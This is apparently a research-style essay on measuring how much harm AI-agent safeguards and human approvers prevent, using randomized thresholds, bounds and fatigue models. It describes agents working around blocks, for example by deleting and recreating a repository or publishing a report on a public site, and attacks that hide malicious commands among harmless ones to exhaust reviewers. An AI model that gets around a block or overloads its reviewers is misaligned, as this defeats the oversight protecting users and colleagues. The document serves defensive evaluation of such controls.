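Lowering the release probability as scores rise makes some estimates more precise and others less. Suppose a safeguard blocks 500 actions with scores just above the threshold, 50 of which would do harm, and 500 with very high scores, 450 of which would. If the operator releases 5% of all blocked actions, 25 harmful ones run on average. Releasing 32% of the lower-scoring actions and 2% of the higher-scoring ones also lets 25 harmful actions run on average. This reduces the standard error of the estimated number of harmful actions near the threshold from about 31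 to 10, but raises the standard error of the estimated total from about 97 to 149. The falling release probability is therefore better for deciding whether to move the threshold, while a more uniform one is better for estimating how much harm the safeguard prevents in total, at least if the harms are of similar size.

The large weights made Stripe's estimates of precision and recall unstable. The company tracked both over a rolling 90-day window. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts 10,000 times, so the estimates changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window. For agents, the highest scores presumably belong to actions such as wiping a production database. An estimate of total harm would therefore depend on releasing a few of the actions that the operator has the most reason to block.

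Outcomes also take time to appear. Cardholders may need weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge, and Manapat waits about 60 days before using data on a payment. In *Virtual Control Group*, a Meta paper on financial fraud, Tocker (2022) mentions the same delay as a drawback of control groups. Tocker adds that control groups let bad activity into the system and that product or regulatory constraints often rule them out. Agent operators also risk irreversible harm, which payment companies mostly avoid. A fraudulent charge is for a known amount that a merchant can absorb, but nobody can recall customer data that an agent has published.

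### Asking an approver to reconsider

When a person must make the final decision, the operator can randomize a suggestion to that person instead of the decision itself. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, did this with a South African consumer lender whose senior managers thought branch staff were rejecting too many applicants. The lender's usual loan lasted four months at 200% annual interest, and about 20% of new borrowers defaulted.

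Between September and November 2004, more than 3,000 people applied for their first loan at eight branches. Loan officers approved about 1,700 of them and sorted the rejected applications into two groups. They considered 705 egregious, for reasons such as suspected fraud or extremely poor credit history, and 787 marginal. The officers then entered the rejected applications into a computer program, which never suggested approving an egregious one. For marginal ones, it randomly displayed "approve" or "still reject". The chance of "approve" was 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse scores.

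Management told the officers to follow the computer every time, but branch managers' pay depended partly on loan performance, and the branches often refused. Of the 325 applicants for whom the screen displayed "approve", 172 (53%) got a loan. Of the 462 for whom it displayed "still reject", seven got one. The lender didn't tell applicants that chance played a part.

By May 2005, borrowers had repaid 71.5% of the 172 additional loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 loans that officers had approved on their own. Chance could explain the gap (p = 0.08). After staff costs, the lender earned an estimated 201 rand, or $32, on each additional loan and 284 rand on each ordinary one. Among applicants with low credit scores, the additional loans did better than the ordinary ones, with 75.3% repaid in full against 69.2%. There were only 85 such additional loans, so this could be luck, but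 the result gives little support to the officers' original rejections.

These repayment rates cover only loans that the branches agreed to make after the message. There is still no repayment record for the 153 applicants they turned down despite it, so the selective labels problem is smaller but not solved.

Karlan and Zinman therefore measured the effect of access to credit by comparing all 325 people in the "approve" group with all 462 in the "still reject" group, whether or not they got a loan. Comparing borrowers with everyone else would have been misleading, since the branches may have picked the best prospects. Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that didn't know about the experiment reached 626 of the 787 households. Applicants in the "approve" group were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and six points less likely to report hunger at home, but scored somewhat worse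 on mental health. The message raised the chance of getting a loan by about 50 percentage points, so Karlan and Zinman double these differences to estimate the effect of getting one.

*Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2009) describes a lender in Manila that randomly accepted some marginally creditworthy applicants. This is random release, which is more direct than encouragement. It produces a larger difference between the groups for the same number of applications, but the lender's staff lose their veto.

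An approver who blocks an agent's action could mark the block as clear or doubtful. In a random half of the doubtful cases, the software would then show a message asking the approver to reconsider and to allow the action unless they can name a specific danger. The operator would log the first verdict, the label, the probability of showing the message, whether it appeared, and the final verdict. Nobody would have to run a command that still looks dangerous after a second look, but the experiment would measure only the blocks on which people change their minds.

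Approvers may also start calling every block clear to avoid the extra questions that come with marking one as doubtful. The South African officers labeled 47% of their rejections egregious, and the experiment produced no evidence about those. Messages may also affect later decisions. Someone who has been asked five times to reconsider may start allowing more actions at the first attempt, including ones that would not have triggered a message.

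Most users of coding agents block too few actions for this design to be useful. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts, so 1,000 prompts yield about 30 refusals to reconsider and 970 approvals. An operator would learn more by asking a random half of users to take a second look before approving. This makes the experimental group stricter than usual, so the experiment exposes nobody to extra risk. The marginal actions are then the ones users reject on the second look. Users may well reject more when asked a better question, since Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

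### Actions, sessions, accounts or deployments

Randomizing each gated action separately can give misleading results, despite the large sample, because a block changes what the agent does next. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent instead published the same report on a public code-sharing site. The cause was a technical failure, but a block on the upload could have had the same effect. If each action were randomized separately, the stricter rules might block the harmless upload and the looser rules might then allow the publication. The leak would count against the looser rules, although it would never have happened without the block.

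Auto mode adds to the problem because it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the process if no user is present. An agent might try three versions of a command, all of which the stricter configuration would block and the looser one would allow. Under the stricter configuration, the user takes over after the third attempt. If a coin flip chooses the configuration for each action, the user takes over only one time in eight, and otherwise one of the versions gets through. The results would then describe a mixture of the two configurations that no operator would deploy.

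Manapat warned of the same problem in payments, where a fraudster may try a stolen card ten times in a row. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being released, the fraudster has about a 40% chance of at least one success. Manapat recommended allowing or blocking all payments in a checkout session together.

Assigning whole agent sessions contains these effects if sessions don't influence each other, but often they do. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the vehicle company Nuro describes keeping three or four sessions open in parallel. If one session blocks a command, he could try it in another. A user annoyed with a strict session could also close it and start a new one, which would have an even chance of landing in the looser arm. Assigning accounts prevents both, because all of a user's sessions get the same rules.

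Users can still leave auto mode, and about 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. If the stricter configuration drives more people to that mode, the operator should count the resulting harm in the stricter arm, because dropping those sessions would make the stricter configuration look safer than it is.

Even accounts aren't fully separate when colleagues share a repository. An agent in the looser arm may delete a branch that belongs to someone in the stricter arm. This causes no error if the operator attributes the harm to the session that ran the command rather than to the person who lost the work. If harm is hard to trace, or if developers in the two arms change how they work together, the operator has to randomize whole teams or deployments instead of accounts.

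Randomizing larger units leaves fewer independent assignments. Anthropic mentions that Garner Health turned on auto mode for all 550 of its employees through central settings. If each employee ran ten sessions a week, an operator could randomize 5,500 sessions a week, 550 accounts or a single deployment. Comparing one deployment with another would be nearly worthless, since two companies differ in much more than their safeguards. Sessions from the same account also resemble each other, so an operator who randomizes 550 accounts can't analyze the data as though it had assigned 5,500 sessions independently. This loss of statistical power is especially serious when the harms are rare.

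For most comparisons of configurations, randomizing by account is reasonable. Operators who want to release single blocked actions can limit carry-over by randomizing only the first block in each session. If the action runs, the rest of the session continues under the normal rules, and all later harm in that session counts as part of the outcome. Comparing these sessions with those where the first block stood measures the effect of the first block, including whatever the agent tried instead, but not the effects of later blocks.

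### Setting up the lottery

Before randomizing, the operator should divide the units into groups, or *strata*, that differ in risk. For single actions, the natural strata are action types such as deletions, network calls and permission changes, each with its own release probability. The operator can group accounts by last month's mix of commands, since their agents' later actions aren't yet known, and can also take users' own rules into account. In auto mode, deny rules and rules that require a prompt take effect before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. A heavily customized account may therefore behave much the same in either arm.

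A hash function can assign accounts to arms. It turns an account identifier and the experiment's name into a number that looks random but is the same every time. Accounts with numbers in the lower half of the range might go to the looser arm. Each user then stays in one arm on every device, the operator doesn't need to store a list of assignments, and nobody can quietly redraw an assignment they dislike. Including the experiment's name prevents the same people from landing in the looser arm of every experiment. If the operator knows all the accounts in advance, it can sort each stratum by this number and split the list in half, which balances the arms exactly. Subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of a task, should inherit the arm of the session that started them.

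Users and approvers shouldn't know which arm they are in, or they may check more carefully in the looser one. The people who grade harm shouldn't know either. The operator can announce the experiment without revealing the assignments, though users may also need to consent to it. Denial messages should have the same wording in both arms, because the agent reads them too. Concealment will never be perfect, since a developer who suddenly gets three times as many denials will suspect they are in the stricter arm.

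The operator should run both configurations on every gated action, enforce only the one assigned to that arm, and log the other's verdict. The log then identifies the marginal actions, which the looser configuration allows and the stricter one blocks. The operator can check what those actions did in the looser arm and count how many were blocked in the stricter arm. The unenforced check has to run at the time of the action because some of its inputs change. For example, Claude Code's classifier receives the current state of a repository before it evaluates a command that could discard uncommitted work, and that state might be different in a replay the next morning.

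Running the second stage silently takes little extra compute when comparing Claude Code's first stage with both stages. Both arms already run the first stage, so the stricter arm adds only a silent second stage for the flagged actions. Anthropic designed the two stages to share almost all of their input, which the model can reuse from its cache. Human approvers are harder to run silently, because a second person whose opinion has no effect would still have to spend as much time on it as on a real decision.

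The silent verdicts also show where two sessions begin to diverge. In an experiment that assigns sessions, both arms treat a session identically until the first action on which their configurations disagree. If they never disagree, the assignment can't have affected the session, and the operator can exclude it from both arms to remove a lot of irrelevant variation. After the first disagreement, the histories differ, so later marginal actions in the two arms are no longer fairly matched. The operator should compare all harm from that point on instead of matching later actions one by one.

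The operator has to record the probability behind every draw at the time of the draw, because the operator may change the release schedule or the split between arms later. In the South African experiment, the chance of "approve" depended on the applicant's credit score, so 86% of the "approve" group had better scores, compared with 71% of the "still reject" group. A raw comparison would have attributed some of the advantages of a better credit score to the loans. Karlan and Zinman knew the probabilities and could adjust for them.

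## From two arms to an estimate of blocked-action harm

When the experiment ends, the operator has a block rate and a harm rate for each arm. The looser arm let more actions run, so it should also show more harm. Dividing the extra harm by the extra actions gives an average per marginal action:

[H(L) − H(S)] / [B(S) − B(L)].

H is the number of harms per gated action, B is the block rate, and L and S denote the looser and stricter arms. The comparison of two patent examiners used the same ratio, with patents in place of blocks.

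### Why the ratio describes marginal actions

Let D(S) = 1 if the stricter configuration would block a particular action and 0 if it would allow it. D(L) is the looser configuration's verdict on the same action. If the action lands in the stricter arm, the harm that follows is

Y(0) − D(S) · [Y(0) − Y(1)],

which is the harm from allowing the action minus whatever a block prevents. In the looser arm, D(L) replaces D(S). Both expressions use the same Y(0) and Y(1), which is where the exclusion restriction enters, together with the assumption that the verdict on one action doesn't change the harm from another.

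The operator then averages over the actions in each arm and subtracts. Because a lottery assigned the arms, the average of Y(0) is the same in both, apart from chance, and cancels:

H(L) − H(S) = E[(D(S) − D(L)) · (Y(0) − Y(1))].

For any action that both configurations allow or both block, D(S) − D(L) is zero, so these actions drop out. For a marginal action it is 1. For an action that only the looser configuration blocks, it would be −1, and the harm would count with the wrong sign. Nested thresholds rule out such actions, which leaves

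H(L) − H(S) = P(marginal) · E[Y(0) − Y(1) | marginal].

Nesting also makes B(S) − B(L) equal to P(marginal), so dividing by it leaves the average of Y(0) − Y(1) among marginal actions. To read this as the average harm that marginal actions would do, the operator must also assume that Y(1) is zero. This assumption holds if the agent gives up after a block and nobody else completes the task. We assume for now that it holds.

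### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Stricter arm | Looser arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated actions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Blocked actions | 20,000 (2.0%) | 12,000 (1.2%) | 8,000 |
| Harms | 220 | 300 | 80 |

The looser arm let 8,000 more actions run and had 80 more harms, so about 1% of marginal actions do harm.

If harms are rare and independent, the variance of each count is about equal to the count. The difference of 80 then has a standard error of √(220 + 300), or about 23, and a 95% interval from 35 to 125. Dividing by 8,000 gives 0.4% to 1.6%. The interval is wide mainly because each arm has a couple of hundred harms unrelated to marginal actions, and their number varies by chance.

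The number of marginal actions is also an estimate, but its standard error is only about 180, so it adds almost no uncertainty to the ratio. It adds much more if the two thresholds are very close. With block rates of 2.00% and 1.98%, the difference would be 200 actions with a standard error of about 200, and the ratio could take almost any value. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that ordinary confidence intervals can be misleading in this situation and recommend testing candidate values instead. For each candidate rate r, the operator checks whether the extra harms minus r times the extra blocks could plausibly be zero. The confidence interval consists of every r that passes.

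The calculation must also account for the unit of assignment. If the operator assigned whole sessions and every harmful session produced four harms, the 520 harms would come from only 130 sessions. The standard error would double to about 46, and the interval would run from −0.1% to 2.1%, so the operator could no longer rule out that marginal actions are harmless.

### The 12,000 actions that both arms block

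The 1% figure covers only the 8,000 marginal actions. Both configurations block another 12,000 actions per million, none of which ran. These are probably more dangerous, since they have the highest risk scores. Blocking them prevents 120 harms if 1% of them would do harm, and 6,000 if half would. The experiment therefore measures only the harm prevented by raising the block rate from 1.2% to 2.0%, which could be a small part of all the harm the safeguard prevents.

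A third arm with a threshold between the other two shows how harm changes along the scale.

| Blocked per million | Harms per million | Additional actions allowed | Additional harms | Harm per additional action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 220 | – | – | – |
| 16,000 | 244 | 4,000 | 24 | 0.6% |
| 12,000 | 300 | 4,000 | 56 | 1.4% |

Each row compares an arm with its stricter neighbor. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the same procedure for examiners ranked by leniency. They take a flat rate across pairs as a sign that cases outside the observed range have similar effects. Here the rate rises, as it should if the risk score works. But the rise of 0.8 percentage points has a standard error of about one point, so the true curve could be flat or falling. Adding more arms gives a finer curve but makes each estimate noisier.

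Extending the curve to the 12,000 actions that no arm allows would add three more slices of 4,000, and the resulting estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumption about how the curve continues.

| Assumption about the 12,000 actions | Harms they would do |
|---|---|
| The rate stays at 1.4% | 168 |
| The rate rises by 0.8 points per slice | 360 |
| The rate grows by the same factor per slice | about 1,150 |
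| No assumption | 0 to 12,000 |

The straight line and the constant growth factor both fit the two observed rates exactly, but their totals differ by a factor of three. The rate may also jump at points on the scale where no smooth curve would predict it. For example, a safeguard might give its top scores to commands that wipe production databases, which are a different kind of action from the doubtful file deletions just above the threshold.

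### Reporting a range instead

The operator can report every total that the data allow instead of choosing a curve. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) used about 595,000 New York City bail cases to compare extrapolation with bounds. They asked what share of detained defendants would have missed a court date or been arrested again if judges had released them.

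| Method | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 56% | 55% |
| Quadratic curve | 66% | 66% |
| Local straight line | 68% | 61% |
| Bounds | 31% to 68% | 32% to 79% |

The bounds assume only that judges receive cases at random and affect misconduct only through release. For Black defendants, the straight-line extrapolation has a 95% interval of 53% to 60%, which contains neither of the other two extrapolations. That interval accounts for sampling error but assumes the curve is a straight line. The bounds don't assume a shape, but they widen to between 21% and 86% when sampling error is included.

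Bounds are more informative for bail than they would be for agents. Misconduct on bail is common, so the cases that some judges release are enough to put the lowest possible misconduct rate at about half the highest. In the invented agent example, the stricter arm blocks 20,000 actions, and the looser arm reveals 80 harms among them. The total for all 20,000 is therefore between 80 and 12,080 harms, so the upper bound is about 150 times the lower.

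An operator can also use what it already knows to narrow the range that Chen and colleagues derive. It can enter tighter limits than the default, which allows for anything from none to all of the blocked actions being harmful. With several approvers or arms, the final range runs from the highest of their lower limits to the lowest of their upper limits. Suppose 9,000 of the 12,000 actions are deletions in repositories with hourly backups, and the operator is confident that at most 5% of those deletions would cause a loss that matters. The upper limit for the 12,000 then falls to 3,450 harms, made up of 450 deletions and all 3,000 other actions.

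With nested thresholds, the stricter arm doesn't narrow this range. It gives a range of 220 to 20,220 harms per million with no blocking, and the looser arm's range of 300 to 12,300 lies entirely inside that. Kolesár and colleagues show that a common ranking is the least favorable case for bounds. If approvers disagree, one of them may allow some actions that the most lenient one blocks, which makes the ratio unreliable but helps narrow the bounds. For example, suppose one approver blocks 10,000 actions per million and has 300 harms, while another blocks 12,000 and has 900. Their ranges are 300 to 10,300 and 900 to 12,900, so together they give 900 to 10,300.

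An assumption about the order of risk is more useful. Kolesár and colleagues suggest that people whom judges would release only under pressure are riskier on average than those they release now, and less risky than those they would still detain. For agents, the same assumption implies that the 12,000 actions blocked in both arms would be at least as dangerous on average as the marginal ones. At the marginal actions' harm rate of 1%, the 12,000 would cause at least 120 harms, which raises the lower limit for all 20,000 blocked actions from 80 to 200. The operator has to trust its risk score to make this assumption, which doesn't change the upper limit.

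Some methods can produce a single number instead of a range. Liu and colleagues do this by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to the outcome itself. They also require every kind of case to have some chance of being observed. A fixed threshold violates this requirement because no action above the looser threshold runs. If the possible harm is tolerable, the operator can meet the requirement by letting a few of these actions run with known probabilities.

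Bounds can be a better basis for a decision than a single estimate, even when the estimate's assumptions hold. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment, using ten simulated loan officers to determine which outcomes to hide. A classifier trained on bounds predicted repayment more accurately than one trained on exact estimates, even when the exact method's assumption was true. They suspect the ratio in the exact method was too unstable. Because the test measured loan predictions, it doesn't show which method estimates harm better, but the same instability affects two arms with nearly equal thresholds.

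Bounds can also be too wide to be useful. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) warns that this happens when the random assignment has little influence on decisions, and that bounds deteriorate quickly when there are fewer arms than possible decisions. A safeguard that can allow an action, block it or ask the user has three possible decisions, so an operator who wants to bound the effect of each should use at least three arms.

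None of this matters much for choosing between the tested settings, because both block the 12,000 actions. The operator should report the marginal rate as its main result, add the range for all blocked actions, and present any extrapolation as a scenario.

It should also deploy the configuration it tested. Kolesár and colleagues considered ordering the strictest 90% of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Without further assumptions, the misconduct rate among the additional Black defendants released could be anything from 0% to 100%, since strict judges might release people whom no judge releases now. Sending all cases to the lenient judges would produce the same release rate, but in that case the misconduct rate can be calculated from the data and is 53%. Similarly, telling human approvers to block 1.2% of actions instead of 2.0% could let through a very different set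 of 8,000 actions from the one in the experiment.

### Harm the action would have done and harm the block prevented

Agents don't always give up after a block. Suppose an agent tries to delete a remote branch, which would make a colleague lose ten hours of work, and the safeguard blocks the command.

| What happens next | Harm after the block | Harm the block prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes only local branches | 0 hours | 10 hours |
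| The user retries the command with manual approval | 10 hours | 0 hours |
| The agent deletes and recreates the whole repository | 40 hours | −30 hours |

The *gross harm*, Y(0), is ten hours in every row. The *net harm prevented*, Y(0) − Y(1), ranges from ten hours to minus thirty. The two can differ a lot for agents, but they are equal in bail studies of misconduct before trial, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offense outside.

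The ratio of the arms estimates net harm. To estimate gross harm, the operator uses the silent verdicts in the looser arm to find the marginal actions, then follows each one and counts the harm it caused. Suppose 96 of the 8,000 marginal actions caused harm, or 1.2%, compared with a net figure of 1%. Workarounds in the stricter arm might explain the gap of 16 harms, but so might chance, since the net figure has a standard error of 23 harms. The gross figure is more precise, with an interval of about 1.0% to 1.4%, because it leaves out unrelated harms, but it requires someone to trace each harm to a particular action.

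| Design | Gross harm | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Two automated configurations | Follow marginal actions in the looser arm | Compare all harm between the arms |
| Strict and lenient human approvers | Not available, since nobody knows which actions are marginal | Compare all harm between their caseloads |
| Random release of single blocked actions | Follow the released actions | Compare sessions with a released first block and sessions where it stood |
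| Random message to reconsider | Follow the actions approvers allow after the message | Compare everyone who could have received it, by whether they did |

An operator choosing a strictness setting needs the net figure, because it describes what will happen to users and their colleagues. The gross figure helps explain the net one. If marginal actions do a lot of harm and blocking them prevents almost none, the agent or the user is probably getting around the blocks. Loosening the safeguard would then be a poor response. The operator should first close the workaround, for example by making the agent ask before trying another way to do the same thing.

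The net figure also depends on how the agent responds to a block. According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, and it did one or the other in all three incidents that the company describes as prevented. If that is typical, net harm is close to gross harm for Claude Code. But Anthropic gives no count of the exceptions, and a new model that tries harder to finish its task could change the net figure even if the harm of each command stayed the same.

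Retries also inflate the denominator, the number of extra blocks in the stricter arm. An agent in that arm may try the same deletion three times, producing three blocked actions where the looser arm has one allowed action. Dividing by the extra blocks would then understate the harm per attempted deletion. Retries also add to the stricter arm's gated actions, which can make its harm rate per action look low. If the operator assigned sessions or accounts to the arms, it should compare harm per session or per account, and interpret the ratio as harm prevented per extra block rather than per attempted action.

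### Grading how bad a harm is

So far every harm has counted the same, but leaking a customer database is much worse than losing a scratch file. Anthropic's 0–10 scale for Claude Code sessions is one way to distinguish them. A score of 10 is for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

The scale ranks harms by severity but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. Nobody would accept a leak of all the company's source code to avoid eleven incidents that score 1, even though the eleven have a higher total score. The operator should therefore not compare average scores. It can instead count the harms at or above a level chosen in advance, such as Anthropic's threshold of 7, and calculate the ratio from that count. It can also calculate the ratio from hours of repair work or money lost, although a single disaster may then determine the result.

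Grades should reflect what happened to the people affected. A transcript shows that an agent deleted rows from a database, but not whether an engineer restored them in ten minutes or a customer lost a month of records. Leaving out harms that the user requested, as Anthropic did, could bias an experiment. The stricter arm has more manual approvals, so graders who treat a click on "approve" as a request will exclude more harms from that arm. The operator should count all harms first and report the requested ones separately.

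### Harms that arrive late or never

Many harms never reach the operator's records. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, illustrates this with 10,000 fraudulent card payments. The network declines 4,000 of them and lets 6,000 through. Nobody reports 2,000 of those 6,000, and the reports on another 1,500 arrive too late for the next model. About 200 of the remaining 2,500 are mislabeled, which leaves about 2,300 correct records, or 38% of the frauds that went through.

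Agent operators miss harms in the same way. A leaked key may go unused for months, and a user may never connect a broken report with a file that an agent changed long before. If the operator in the invented example recorded only 38% of harms in each arm, the 80 extra recorded harms would imply about 210 actual ones, and the harm rate of marginal actions would be 2.6% instead of 1%.

The recorded share may also depend on the kind of harm. Dhama points out that a network disproportionately sees the easy frauds that banks report quickly. With agents, people will probably notice a deleted file sooner than leaked data. If the looser arm mainly adds leaks, the recorded difference understates the true one by more than the overall reporting rate suggests.

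Dhama's correction weights each recorded case by one over its chance of being recorded. If people report a quarter of all leaks from actions that ran, and half of those reports arrive in time, each recorded leak counts eight times. The operator has to estimate these chances, and when a chance is small, a small error in it can change the weight a lot. The method also can't recover harms that have no chance of being reported, such as when an agent sends a stranger's personal data to the wrong address and the stranger never finds out. To find such cases, the operator needs to investigate a random sample of sessions in both arms, whether or not anyone complained, and contact outsiders where necessary.

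### Watching both arms equally

A security team that uses denials to choose which sessions to investigate will find a larger share of the harm in the stricter arm. In the invented example, a moderate difference in detection rates between the arms reverses the sign of the estimate.

| Share of harms detected, stricter arm / looser arm | Recorded harms, stricter arm / looser arm | Apparent harm per marginal action |
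|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 220 / 300 | 1.0% |
| 60% / 60% | 132 / 180 | 0.6% |
| 90% / 70% | 198 / 210 | 0.15% |
| 95% / 65% | 209 / 195 | −0.2% |

The true counts are the same in every row, and a larger experiment would only give the wrong answer more precisely.

The remedy is to search for harm the same way in both arms and to hide the arm assignment from the people who judge the harm. The operator should fix a follow-up period before the experiment starts, for example 60 days from each session, and count only harms that surface within it. The operator can use past incidents to choose the length. The final analysis has to wait until sessions from the last week of the experiment have had their full 60 days. Security teams can still investigate anything urgent, but the operator should separately count harms they find by investigating a denial, unless the ordinary search would also have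 found them.

Blinding the graders takes some work because the denials in a transcript reveal which arm the session was in. One person can write a short account of the damage, including what was lost, who was affected and how long the repair took, without mentioning blocks or risk scores. A second person can then grade the account without seeing the session. If a model does the grading, it should get the same account, and people should regrade a random sample. Anthropic doesn't report hiding the permission mode from its grading model, so the grades in its comparison of manual approval and auto mode may partly reflect the mode itself.

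### Counting the work that blocks prevent

Most marginal actions in the example are harmless, and stopping one harmful action means blocking 99 useful ones. The operator should measure the resulting loss to users as a second outcome, with the same arms and follow-up period. Waiting time and retries are easy to log but miss tasks that users abandon. Completed tasks per account capture more of the loss.

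Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This may be because productive developers adopted auto mode sooner. Random assignment would rule out that explanation, but a pull request can still be trivial or wrong, so the operator should also check how many the team accepted.

Suppose the stricter arm in the example loses 400 hours of work, or three minutes per extra block. It prevents 80 harms, so it loses five hours of work per harm prevented. With the interval of 35 to 125 harms, the loss is between about three and eleven hours per harm. The stricter setting is worthwhile if the average harm takes two days to repair, but not if it takes half an hour. If the average is six hours, the experiment doesn't settle whether the stricter setting is worthwhile, and the operator needs either more data or a better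 estimate of the average repair time.

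## How approval fatigue and drift distort the comparison

The calculations so far treat each arm's strictness as fixed, but when people make the final decision, strictness changes as they work. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in an approver's attention as prompts accumulate, and *drift* is a change over time in how strict an approver or configuration is in practice. Fatigue can set in within an afternoon, while drift may take months. Random assignment doesn't prevent either, because both begin after assignment.

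### Attention within a session

The best current evidence on fatigue comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers. They refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. The research vendor running the sessions swapped in the dangerous command partway through each one.

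Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of these commands and missed the rest. After 50 or more prompts, they refused only about 5%. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the swapped prompt at random. This matters because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts and are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Suppose nobody tires, but careful readers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and fast clickers refuse 3%. To produce the published figures, careful readers would have to make up 82% of the early group and 12% of the late one. That difference is implausibly large, so fatigue probably explains much of the decline, but perhaps not all of it. To rule out a difference between the groups, the study would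 have to choose each position at random in advance and make every session long enough to reach it.

The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have approved actions more freely. But if they knew they were being watched, they may have read more closely, so the bias could go either way. Anthropic also makes the product that did better in the study. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that classifiers work better than constant prompting, but wants independent confirmation of the claims about malicious instructions in the same announcement. The tester study would also benefit from independent confirmation, especially since the announcement gives only summary figures.

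A browser game provides weaker evidence, but from many more decisions. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied about 409,000 commands against a clock. They missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands, then more toward the end of a run. The clock was running out by then, so haste may explain the rise just as well as fatigue.

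Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked practitioners how such habits form. They interviewed 18 people and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Familiarity was the main reason people read requests less closely, and the number of requests had a similar effect. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Some also paid less attention in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can do little damage. This suggests that the testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code.

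In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others. They may well overestimate their own care, but their answers give a reason not to apply the testers' decline to every kind of command. At the end of a long day, an approver may still notice an obvious deletion but miss a harmless-looking script that sends out credentials.

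### How a stricter arm can stop fewer dangerous actions

Many configurations escalate doubtful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Stricter versions send the reviewer more prompts, so the arms differ in how much attention the reviewer gives each prompt as well as in strictness.

Suppose each approver at a central review desk covers 1,000 gated actions per shift, ten of them dangerous. The looser configuration sends the approver 40 actions, including six of the dangerous ones, and lets the rest run. The stricter configuration sends 200, including nine of the dangerous ones. If approvers refuse dangerous commands at the testers' rates, 17% for the first 50 prompts of a shift and 5% after that, the refusal rate stays at 17% in the looser arm because each approver sees only 40 prompts. In the stricter arm, three quarters of the prompts come after the first 50, so the average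 refusal rate for dangerous commands falls to 8%.

Suppose also that approvers refuse 2% of harmless prompts, whether or not they are tired, and that every dangerous action that runs does one unit of harm. Over 1,000 shifts, the results would be as follows.

| | Looser arm | Stricter arm | Stricter arm without fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Dangerous actions that reach an approver | 6,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
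| Dangerous actions refused | 1,020 | 720 | 1,530 |
| Harmless actions refused | 680 | 3,820 | 3,820 |
| Harms | 8,980 | 9,280 | 8,470 |

The stricter arm blocks 2,840 more actions than the looser one and has 300 more harms. No blocks caused harm, but dividing the difference in harms by the difference in blocks gives about −11%, as if every nine or ten extra blocks had caused one. If attention had stayed at 17%, the same calculation would have given +14%.

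The extra prompts show approvers 3,000 dangerous actions that the looser configuration would have let through unseen, and the approvers refuse 240 of them. But the prompts also tire the approvers, who miss 540 dangerous actions that they would have refused under the looser configuration. Those 540 violate the common ranking that the ratio depends on, because only the looser configuration blocks them.

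Let n be the number of dangerous actions that reach approvers in an arm, and a the share of them that approvers refuse. With S and L for the stricter and looser arms as before, the stricter arm stops more dangerous actions only if

n(S) · a(S) > n(L) · a(L).

Here n rises by half, so the stricter arm does worse than the looser one once attention falls by more than a third. At the testers' rates, this happens at about 95 prompts per shift, assuming nine of them are still dangerous.

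The stricter configuration did cause 300 extra harms on this desk, and they matter to an operator with no plans to hire more approvers. But the blocks worked, and the extra harms came from giving each approver too many prompts. The ratio therefore does not measure the harm that blocked actions would have done, or show that the blocks were useless.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model with the same trade-off. A guard scores 125 agent actions for risk and escalates those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

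r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points per review until the catch rate reaches 20% after 65.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
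|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two thirds. An attacker can also exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25 and 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time if the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, but never if it escalates 26%.

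These results come from a model, and Turan acknowledges that they follow from its assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers of agent actions. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas fresh testers in Anthropic's study missed 83% of the dangerous commands. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The model shows that more escalation can reduce safety, but an operator can't use it to find the point at which this happens for a particular review desk.

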